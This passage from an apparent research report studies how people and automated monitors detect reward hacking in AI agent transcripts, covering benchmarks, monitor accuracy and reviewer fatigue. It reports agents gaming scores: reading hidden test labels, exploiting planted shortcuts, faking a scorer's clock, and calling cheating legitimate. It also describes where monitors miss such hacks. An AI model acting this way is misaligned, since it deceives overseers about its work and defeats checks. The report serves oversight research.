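Reviewers have to agree on what qualifies as reward hacking before they can count cases. In one programming task, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have picked up the habit by cheating in training, but acknowledged that it was not clearly cheating. The instructions for another task allowed only a few mathematical operations, and models often used forbidden ones and scored well. METR left this task out of one count because it could not tell whether the models had broken the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it.

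Asking the model about its behavior settles some cases. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. But on some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what users wanted.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI agents build prediction models from tables of artificial data. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but did not work on a hidden one. In one task, for example, several rows came from the same source, so an agent could predict a test row by looking up that source's other rows instead of learning from the data. Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as containing reward hacking.

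In another of the three tasks, the labels were random, so no honest method could reliably beat 50% accuracy. Agents often read the off-limits test labels and used them to compare candidate models. The judges were told to count this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution made use of it. In the dataset described below, METR labels an attempt as reward hacking even if it fails, so it might have classified some of these runs differently.

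The unclear boundary shows in how often the judges agreed. On the other two tasks they gave the same verdict for about 97% of runs, but on the coin-flip task for only 86%. Even that is less impressive than it looks, because both judges answered "no" for most of these runs and would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

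A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 and 0.94 on the first two tasks and 0.52 on the coin-flip task.

### What agreement between reviewers can hide

Developers of automatic filters need transcripts with reliable labels. METR built one such dataset, MALT, to test its monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks. Contractors and METR staff read 2,690 of them and found a behavior of interest in 1,676. Most of those came from models that METR had told to misbehave, and only 103 transcripts show reward hacking that nobody asked for. METR found these by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using a model to classify transcripts, and people then confirmed each one.

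METR presumes that the 8,229 transcripts nobody read closely are benign, but estimates that 6% of them, or about 490, are not. Some of those would show other behaviors that MALT labels, such as giving up early, rather than reward hacking, but the number is almost five times the 103 confirmed cases. Anyone who treats all 8,229 as benign would count a filter's correct flags among them as false alarms.

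Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) introduced the second dataset, TRACE, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They had an AI coding agent invent realistic conversations between a user and a programming assistant, some with a specified kind of reward hack and some without. Three software engineers independently judged whether each transcript was realistic, whether it contained a hack, what kind it was, and how hard it was to detect. The engineers accepted about 81% of the transcripts. The finished dataset has 517 transcripts, averaging 26 messages each, and 249 of them are benign.

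The engineers' kappa was 0.776 for whether a hack was present and 0.820 for its type. A kappa of 0.776 corresponds to about 89% agreement here, because the numbers of hacked and benign transcripts were roughly equal. Deshpande and colleagues removed transcripts on which the engineers strongly disagreed, and the engineers rejected more transcripts in subjective categories, such as needlessly complex code. TRACE therefore contains fewer borderline cases than reviewers would see in practice.

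Agreement shows that reviewers apply a standard in the same way, but they can still all miss the same hacks. Suppose 50 of 100 transcripts contain a hack, and ten of those hacks are too subtle for any of three reviewers to notice. If all three label the other 90 transcripts correctly, their kappa is 1, but each catches only 80% of the hacks. Reviewers who have similar training and look for the same signs could plausibly share blind spots.

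Language models provide a real example. When Deshpande and colleagues tested models on TRACE, the three best agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.812. Yet the best of them reached a detection score of only 63%, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms. (The models dated from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.)

To measure what people miss, researchers need to know about the hacks independently of the people they are testing. Khanna and colleagues met this condition by asking reviewers to find ten known bugs. TRACE nearly meets it, because the generating agent had instructions to include a particular hack. Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well people detected hacks and described their performance as strong. But the correct answers in TRACE are human annotations, so a hack that every annotator overlooked would not count as a miss.

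BaitBench provides a better check by also scoring solutions on a hidden test set. A solution that does much worse there than on the public test has probably used the shortcut, regardless of a reviewer's opinion. The median accuracy gap between the two tests was 25 percentage points in runs that the judges labeled as reward hacking, compared with half a point in other runs. But the judges saw the hidden scores, so their verdicts do not show whether a reader could find the shortcut without those scores.

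People labeled only 31 of the BaitBench runs. The researchers focused on difficult cases, especially ones where the two judges disagreed, though the judges agreed on most of the 31. Excluding unclear verdicts, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. Prasad, Anto and colleagues treat this as a check on hard cases rather than an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy. It doesn't show who was right when a person and a judge differed. The same design could measure how often people miss reward hacking if they read a random selection of runs without seeing the hidden scores, and researchers then compared their verdicts with the gaps.

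### Where the evidence is in a transcript

BaitBench also gives an idea of how much of a transcript bears on the verdict. Both judges labeled 681 runs as reward hacking and cited evidence for each. The table shows how much of the transcripts they cited.

| Evidence | Runs | Median share cited | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of submitted code, where the shortcut was visible in the code | 409 | 8.7% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
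| Steps of the agent's work, all tasks | 679 | 31.2% | 15.3% to 56.4% |
| Steps of the agent's work, coin-flip task only | 41 | 52.3% | 31.2% to 77.7% |

In a 200-line program, 8.7% is about 17 lines, and a tool that highlighted them could save a reviewer much time. In the coin-flip task, however, the judges based all 41 verdicts on how the agent worked, because the final code did not directly show the problem. A program that chooses the best of 500 random models can look the same as a legitimate one. Reviewers need the record of the 500 trials to see where the score came from, and would have almost no chance of catching the problem from the submitted code alone.

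Prasad, Anto and colleagues warn that these figures show where the judges found their evidence, not how likely a human monitor is to notice a hack. The judges could cite those lines because they had read the whole case, including the hidden scores. A person reading the same program for the first time doesn't know which 17 lines matter. A reviewer also may not need every cited line, since several may show the same thing, and might understand the few that matter only after reading the rest.

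Reviewers who rely on the agent's own commentary to save time can miss reward hacking. According to another model's classification of the 681 runs, the agent named the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid in 59.3% of them. But in 42.7% of the runs, it named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. A sentence such as "averaging the earlier records for each device greatly improved accuracy" sounds like good work unless the reader knows that the hidden test will contain new devices.

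The tone of an agent's commentary can also change without any change in its work. Half of the runs included an instruction not to rely on such shortcuts. In 238 pairs of runs, the agent cheated both with and without the instruction. Among these, the instruction raised the share of runs in which the agent openly questioned its method from 9.7% to 26.5%. Reviewers reading the commentary would therefore have found more of the hacks in the runs with the instruction.

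### Comparing transcripts with one another

Some behavior looks suspicious only when compared with other transcripts. When Deshpande and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 one TRACE transcript at a time, its detection score was 45%, but it reached 63% at best when it saw transcripts in groups. Models generally did better with groups of five or ten, and better still when most of the group was benign, presumably because the normal transcripts showed them what to expect. The researchers also noticed that models often took a user's acceptance of the agent's work as proof that nothing was wrong. Human reviewers could easily make the same mistake, and comparing transcripts helps with it.

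Developers can also compare outputs from different stages of training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied models trained on scores from a language-model judge. They built a weakness into the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and observed the model learn to exploit it. A single answer that ends "This response fully meets your needs" is unremarkable, but if almost no answers from early in training end that way and most later ones do, the model has probably learned to write what raises the judge's score.

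Because the researchers had added the bonus themselves, they could calculate when the hacking began. They looked for the first training step at which the bonus clearly changed the average score and the shortcut was also common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result as the reference. In the six training runs where hacking appeared, it began between step 68 and step 478.

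They then built an AI agent to find the starting point without seeing the bonus or the reference. It works as follows:

1. It compares answers from early and late in training and proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference.
2. It measures how common that shortcut is at different steps.
3. It narrows down the step at which the shortcut became common, by repeatedly halving the range.
4. It reads high-scoring answers to check the explanation, and raises no alert if no explanation holds up.

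If a shortcut never disappears once it has become common, repeatedly halving the search range can find its starting point among 512 steps in nine comparisons. A person who read ten answers at each of nine steps would read 90 answers instead of 5,120. Halving works less well when the change is gradual. In a run that rewarded a particular layout, the estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 threshold combinations.

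The best version of the agent missed the reference by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. The researchers compared it with a monitor that judged answers from 16 evenly spaced steps, looking at each step separately. The monitor raised no alert in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores as well did not help.

Five of the researchers also tested whether people can see these shortcuts. They rated the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers from four of the runs. The answers came from before, around and after the start of hacking, but the raters didn't know which period each came from. All five agreed on 85 answers (71%), and at least three agreed on every answer. On 34 of the other 35, their ratings differed by only one level. But they had practiced on labeled examples, and the instructions told them which shortcut to look for. The test shows that people can consistently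 recognize a shortcut already described to them, which is easier than discovering one.

### Sorting a collection before searching it

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a tool that combines comparison with the kind of grouping used for aircraft near-collisions. Meerkat turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, then arranges similar transcripts in groups and subgroups. An AI agent receives the groups, the transcripts and a plain-English description of the forbidden behavior. The agent scans the collection broadly, examines suspicious groups more closely, and gives each transcript a suspicion score.

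The researchers tested Meerkat on collections of 10 to 100 transcripts that contained a few known hacks. The transcripts came from TRACE and ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They measured *average precision*, which is high when the real hacks are at the top of the list. If the only two hacks are ranked first and fourth, the share of transcripts that are hacks is 1/1 down to the first hack and 2/4 down to the second, and the average of these is 0.75. The table shows results with the model Qwen3.5.

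| Transcripts in collection | ImpossibleBench: Meerkat | ImpossibleBench: one transcript at a time | ImpossibleBench: agent without groups | TRACE: Meerkat | TRACE: one transcript at a time | TRACE: agent without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

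Meerkat did better than reading transcripts one at a time on ImpossibleBench but not on TRACE, where the differences were smaller than the margins of error. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, its advantage on ImpossibleBench shrank, and it disappeared for the smallest collections. Grouping transcripts helped most when compared with an agent that searched an unsorted collection. That agent's average precision on TRACE fell from 0.64 with 10 transcripts to 0.20 with 100.

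The effect of collection size is harder to isolate in these figures because the prevalence of hacks changed too. Collections of 10 or 25 transcripts contained exactly one hack, those of 50 contained one or two, and those of 100 contained one to five. Average prevalence therefore fell from 10% to 4% and then stayed at about 3%. A monitor that reads transcripts one at a time treats each the same way in any collection. Its performance declined on TRACE because larger collections contain more benign transcripts that can outrank a hack. A person working down a longer ranked list would have to read further to reach the hack.

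Stein and colleagues also ran Meerkat on real transcripts and checked the results by hand. In CyBench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, an agent has to break into a system or decode a message to obtain a secret string. Meerkat searched 464 successful runs, and the manual check sorted the suspicious ones into three groups:

| What the agent had done | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found a published solution or answer online and used it | 16 |
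| Tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the puzzle properly | 11 |
| Solved the puzzle properly, but the software had misclassified the run | 9 |

A quarter of these 36 runs were false alarms, so the manual check was necessary. Confirmed cheating made up 3.4% of the successful runs. Stein and colleagues describe this as nearly four times as many examples as earlier audits had found, the largest of which reported four. They are comparing counts rather than rates, since the audits covered different runs. The manual check also can't show how much cheating Meerkat missed, because it covered only runs that Meerkat had found suspicious.

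On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, coverage depended on the model Meerkat used. Meerkat found that the developers of the top-ranked entry had given their agent a file of guidance that apparently contained the answers to at least two tasks. In one, the agent was supposed to work out a network of causes from data, but in all five successful runs it wrote down the correct network and attributed it to its "guidelines". Meerkat found the problem in both tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, in one with GPT-5.4, and in neither with GPT-5.4-mini, so a reviewer who relied on the smallest model would have had no reason to open any of these transcripts.

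### How much automatic filters catch

METR estimates that its researchers can handle a monitor with a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitor flagged 87% of the known reward hacks in MALT. If it did equally well on 1,000 runs of which 0.7% contained reward hacks, the rate METR found for o3 on HCAST, it would flag about six of the seven hacks, along with about 50 false alarms. People would have to read about 56 runs instead of 1,000, and about one in nine would contain a hack.

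The 87% figure is probably too high, because MALT contains only hacks that somebody has already found. A hack that produced an ordinary score, contained none of the search terms and got past the classifier would not be in the dataset, so missing it would not lower the figure. METR's monitors also missed a few obvious hacks that staff found by other means. In one transcript, an agent changed the clock that the scorer used, making its program seem 1,000 times faster. A comment in the code described shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

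*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly small, inexpensive models on 5,021 responses from six datasets, including MALT and TRACE. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response about 96% of the time. The two best models that completed the whole test wrongly flagged 2% and 4% of clean responses. The weakest flagged 35%, so it would hardly reduce how much people have to read.

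These averages include weaker results on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets with long records of agents using tools. Their transcripts most resemble an agent's real work. On these two datasets, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and the share of hacks they flagged was 25 to 28 points lower. Length may be part of the reason, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, the kinds of hack they contain and how people checked the labels.

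A filter's input can matter as much as its model. METR found that hiding an agent's private reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, since a hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or other output. In tests by Quan and colleagues, removing the reasoning raised one small model's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered a stronger model's from 0.977 to 0.950. A team therefore has to test a filter on transcripts in the same form that it will read in use. Quan and colleagues also left out every transcript longer than 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 English words, so their scores do not cover the longest transcripts, which take people the most time to read.

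## Fatigue, rare targets, and the number and length of traces

Even after filtering, a reviewer may have to read dozens of transcripts in a row and find nothing wrong in most of them. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1940s, mostly with radar displays, X-rays and simple shapes on a screen. Their work separates three reasons why people miss things:

- *Vigilance decrement*: people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watching.
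- *Prevalence effect*: people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
- *Alert fatigue*: people stop taking warnings seriously after many false ones.

Fatigue, rare targets, and numerous or long traces can each lower a reviewer's catch rate, but the remedies differ. Rest may restore attention, for example, but it doesn't make unwanted traces any less rare.

### Attention over a long session

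*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a clock-like dial and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people could not avoid mistakes.

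*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline in vigilance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later clock experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced it markedly.

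Performance can drop sooner when events come quickly. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people completed 900 trials in 18 minutes, one every 1.2 seconds. Between the first and last tenth of the session, the control group became much worse at telling targets from other events (effect size 1.09). The group that received periodic feedback declined less (effect size 0.40).

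Researchers call this ability *sensitivity*, or d′, and separate it from people's willingness to report a target:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. The invented figures below show why a falling catch rate is ambiguous:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
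| Later, wanting stronger evidence before flagging | 50% | 3.5% | 1.81 |
| Later, less able to tell traces apart | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

The reviewer who wants stronger evidence could get back to 70% by flagging doubtful cases again, but the one who has become less able to tell traces apart could do so only by raising the false alarm rate to about 22%.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement is caused by a loss of sensitivity or a growing reluctance to report. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, and the missing reports can resemble a mixture of both. They also warn that when people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, growing reluctance to report can look like a loss of sensitivity.

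These results apply most directly to someone watching an agent as it works, because a double step on the clock is visible only for a moment, whereas a finished trace stays on the screen. A tired reviewer can reread the trace, but can also skim it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, in which experts study an image until they choose to move on.

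### When unwanted traces are rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested how the rarity of targets affects search in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Training does not remove this effect, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also found in radiologists and airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

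Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people reported more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Correct reports and false alarms both tended to decline over the session, while sensitivity stayed the same.

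How often each type of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. But if rarity explains much of the gap, a filter that raises the overall prevalence of misbehavior to 20% may do little to help reviewers catch a type that still appears in only one in a thousand of the traces it passes on.

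In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets at either 10% or 50% prevalence. The conclusion in the title suggests that rarity causes people to miss targets partly by letting their attention drift.

In both image search and trace review, the material stays in view and the person decides when to stop. But participants in these image-search experiments know what the target looks like and often answer within seconds. Some of their misses come from a habit of answering "absent" too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. That habit should be less of a problem for a reviewer who spends several minutes on a trace and has to write down a reason. However, a reviewer looking for behavior that nobody has described has a harder search than these participants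 do.

### Known targets and second readers

Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down, having two people search together and mixing in a more common kind of target. Only one method increased the detection of rare targets. It gave people bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

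A team reviewing traces could copy this by planting known examples of unwanted behavior. If a reviewer has 600 traces, six of them unwanted, adding 60 planted ones raises prevalence from 1% to 10% and adds 10% more reading. The share of planted traces the reviewer flags also gives a running estimate of the catch rate. That estimate would apply only to behavior like the planted kind, and planting might not improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people read each image.

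A second reviewer is most useful if the two reviewers miss different traces. If each independently catches 70% of unwanted traces, together they catch 91%. If each also wrongly flags 10% of acceptable traces, acting on either reviewer's flag raises the false alarm rate to 19%.

### Approving an agent's requests

The best recent numbers on alert fatigue come from permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

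A high approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness if nearly all the commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they don't approve everything by reflex, although plans may need changing more often than commands do.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply the following overlap:

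| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This is the closest available measurement of how a reviewer's catch rate changes with the number of items, but it doesn't isolate a cause. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had worked longer, seen dozens of harmless requests, and learned that dangerous ones were rare. People whose sessions reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the dangerous command's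 position.

Trace reviewers probably have an advantage over the testers in this task, because their main job is to find problems, whereas a prompt interrupts other work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted people to adopt. On the other hand, the planted commands were more obvious than much unwanted behavior. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to what trace reviewers would catch.

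Frequent prompts can also reduce coverage, because people turn them off, and dangerous commands then run before anyone reviews them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off further prompts for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users grant more autonomy.

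The obvious remedy, cutting false alarms, can let more real problems through. The first stage of Anthropic's automatic check wrongly flagged about 850 of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use (8.5%), and adding a second stage lowered this to about 40 (0.4%). But the second stage also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

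### Evidence from code review

Code review, in which developers check a colleague's changes before adopting them, resembles trace review more closely. Reviewers read long material at their own pace and look for faults that nobody has described to them. But they usually know the project, and they read a finished product rather than a record of events.

*First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether file order matters. Its 106 participants reviewed a set of changes with two planted defects, one in the first file and one in the last. About half the participants saw the files in the opposite order. No participant knew about the defects beforehand.

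| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was statistically significant only for the special case. Participants did not simply stop after finding a defect, since 26 of the 60 who found the one in the first file also found the other, compared with 16 of the 46 who missed the first. Nearly three-quarters of all participants believed that position had not affected them. Reviewers of a long trace might likewise miss a harmful action near the end more often without realizing it.

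*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes from 182 software projects. Each additional file in a set lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to about 60% over ten extra files. Yet the effect on quality looked small. The share of files later involved in a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The share was lowest in sets of around ten files and higher in very small and very large sets.

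This is a loose measure of missed defects, because a later bug fix can involve a file for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen. Files with more comments were also no less likely to need fixing. Comments show where reviewers were active, but a reviewer who left none may have read carefully and found nothing to criticize.

Advice to keep reviews short often relies on weaker data. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports on 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. Developers found far fewer defects per line when a review exceeded 200 lines, and the article recommends reviewing at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It bases its one-hour limit on those two figures, not on tracking how individual reviewers tired. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the larger changes may have had fewer per line. The company that sold the reviewing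 software also produced the analysis.

*A Developer Does a Little Code Review* presents data from work published in 2000, in which reviewers found about one defect every ten minutes at first, but far fewer after 60 to 90 minutes. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could a shrinking supply of easy defects. That supply need not shrink in the same way in trace review, because each new trace may contain a new problem.

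### How people read as an agent's record grows

Observations of people working with agents show that their attention falls well before they have spent hours reviewing. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent on one small spreadsheet task. Most read the agent's plan carefully. While the agent worked, two of them looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the program contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

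The engineers' attention fell as text accumulated, so the cause may have been the volume of text rather than tiredness. The number of functions may not have mattered to them either, since they could check the spreadsheet itself. Catalan and colleagues planted no errors, so their study doesn't show whether the engineers would have missed any.

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed described similar habits. They rarely watched agents in real time. When reviewing finished work, many spot-checked files and summaries, relied on passing tests, or judged the work by the agent's plan. Some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least, such as an unfamiliar programming language. They also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17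 worked at the same company as the interviewers, and interviews can't show how many faults developers missed by taking these shortcuts.

Judging an agent's work by its plan looks especially risky. In 2,646 coding sessions with a recorded plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, on average, agents never carried out 27.7% of the planned steps. Departures from the plan also did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, so following the plan wasn't a sign of good work.

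Repeated corrections give reviewers more to read. Developers told Dhanorkar and Passi that after asking an agent to fix one thing, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. Three rounds of review on a 500-line program could therefore mean reading 1,500 lines, most of which the reviewer has already seen.

### A simple model of number and length

The number of unwanted traces that reviewers find is:

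unwanted traces caught = number of traces × prevalence × coverage × catch rate

All the figures in this model are illustrations, and prevalence here means the share of unwanted traces in the whole collection.

| Traces | Prevalence | Coverage | Catch rate | Unwanted traces caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 70% | 42 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 43% | 70% | 30 |

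The collection contains 10,000 traces, 100 of them unwanted, and reviewers read 60 of the unwanted ones. If fatigue lowers their catch rate from 70% to 50%, they find 30 unwanted traces instead of 42. They would also find about 30 if they read only 43 of the unwanted traces and still caught 70%. If they choose traces at random, that means reading about 4,300 traces instead of 6,000. At four minutes per trace, roughly the time people took per answer in the last Magentic-UI study, they would save over 110 hours.

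Changing one term can change another, though the formula treats them as separate. For example, a filter lowers coverage but makes unwanted traces more common among those people read. Suppose the miss rates from the 2005 baggage experiment applied to traces. Someone who read all 10,000 traces at 1% prevalence would miss 30% of the 100 unwanted ones and catch 70. If a filter instead passed on 120 traces, 60 of them unwanted, the reader would miss 7% of those 60 and catch about 56, which is 14 fewer, while reading about one-eightieth as many traces.

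A reviewer who reads a fixed number of steps is less likely to catch unwanted behavior in a longer trace. If only one of a trace's L steps reveals the behavior and the reviewer reads m steps at random, the chance of reading that step is m/L. For a reviewer who reads 15 steps, the chance is 25% in a 60-step trace and 2.5% in a 600-step trace. The catch rate is lower still if the reviewer can read that step without recognizing its importance.

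Under these assumptions, it makes no difference whether someone reads a few traces fully or many traces partially. Suppose a reviewer has time for 6,000 steps, each trace has 60, prevalence is 1%, and the reviewer recognizes all the evidence they read. The table gives the expected number of catches:

| What reveals the behavior | 100 traces read in full | 400 traces, 15 random steps each |
|---|---|---|
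| One decisive step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Any one of five steps | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Two steps that must be read together | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Reading only part of a trace works well when the behavior leaves several clear signs, such as repeated attempts to open a forbidden file, but badly when the evidence is a combination of steps, such as an instruction at step 5 and an action at step 50 that violates it. In BaitBench, the judges typically cited about a third of an agent's steps, but this figure doesn't show how many of those steps would have been enough on their own.

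The m/L rule also fails when no step contains the evidence. If an agent reports that all tests passed but never ran any, a reviewer has to establish that the log contains no test run. They can't do that by reading a quarter of the log, but a text search for the test command might take seconds.

People don't choose which steps to read at random. Someone who starts at the top and stops after 15 of 60 steps will miss a decisive step at number 40. With a reliable search tool that leads straight to that step, they may need to read only a few steps, however long the trace is.

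### An experiment that would measure the real curve

Researchers could replace these invented catch rates with measured ones by planting unwanted behavior in agents' traces. They would start with traces that several experts had judged acceptable, then add one unwanted action and its consequences to a copy of each. Some reviewers would see the altered version and others the original, so researchers could measure both catch rates and false alarm rates on the same material. The planted behavior should include actions that satisfy the formal specification, such as breaking the vase.

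Each reviewer would work through one session under one of eight combinations:

| Factor | Low | High | How to keep it separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 20 | 60 | Use the same mix of traces in short and long sessions |
| Length of each trace | 15 steps | 60 steps | Keep the same decisive step and add only routine ones |
| Prevalence | 5% | 25% | Swap altered traces for their originals, leaving the total unchanged |

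The researchers would tell reviewers that unwanted behavior might occur, but not how often, and would place the altered traces at random. They could then compare catch rates for the same trace at position 10 and position 50. Giving half the reviewers in long sessions a break would help show whether tiredness caused any decline in catch rates. To measure alert fatigue, the researchers could show another group warnings from an automatic monitor and vary the share of false warnings.

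The software should also record which steps each reviewer opened. A reviewer who never opened the decisive step needs a better way to find it, while one who read it but didn't flag the trace may need more context or expertise. If the catch rate falls, the false alarm rate would show whether reviewers are judging traces less accurately or have become more reluctant to flag them.

A study would need about 93 altered traces per condition to have the usual 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the catch rate dropped from 70% to 50%. It would need more if each reviewer judged several, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. At 5% prevalence, 93 altered traces means about 1,860 traces per condition, or 124 hours of reading at four minutes each. At 1%, it means 9,300 traces and 620 hours. A study of very rare behavior would therefore require a lot of reading time,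 but Anthropic's experiment had more than a thousand sessions with one planted command each, enough for about 130 in each of eight conditions.
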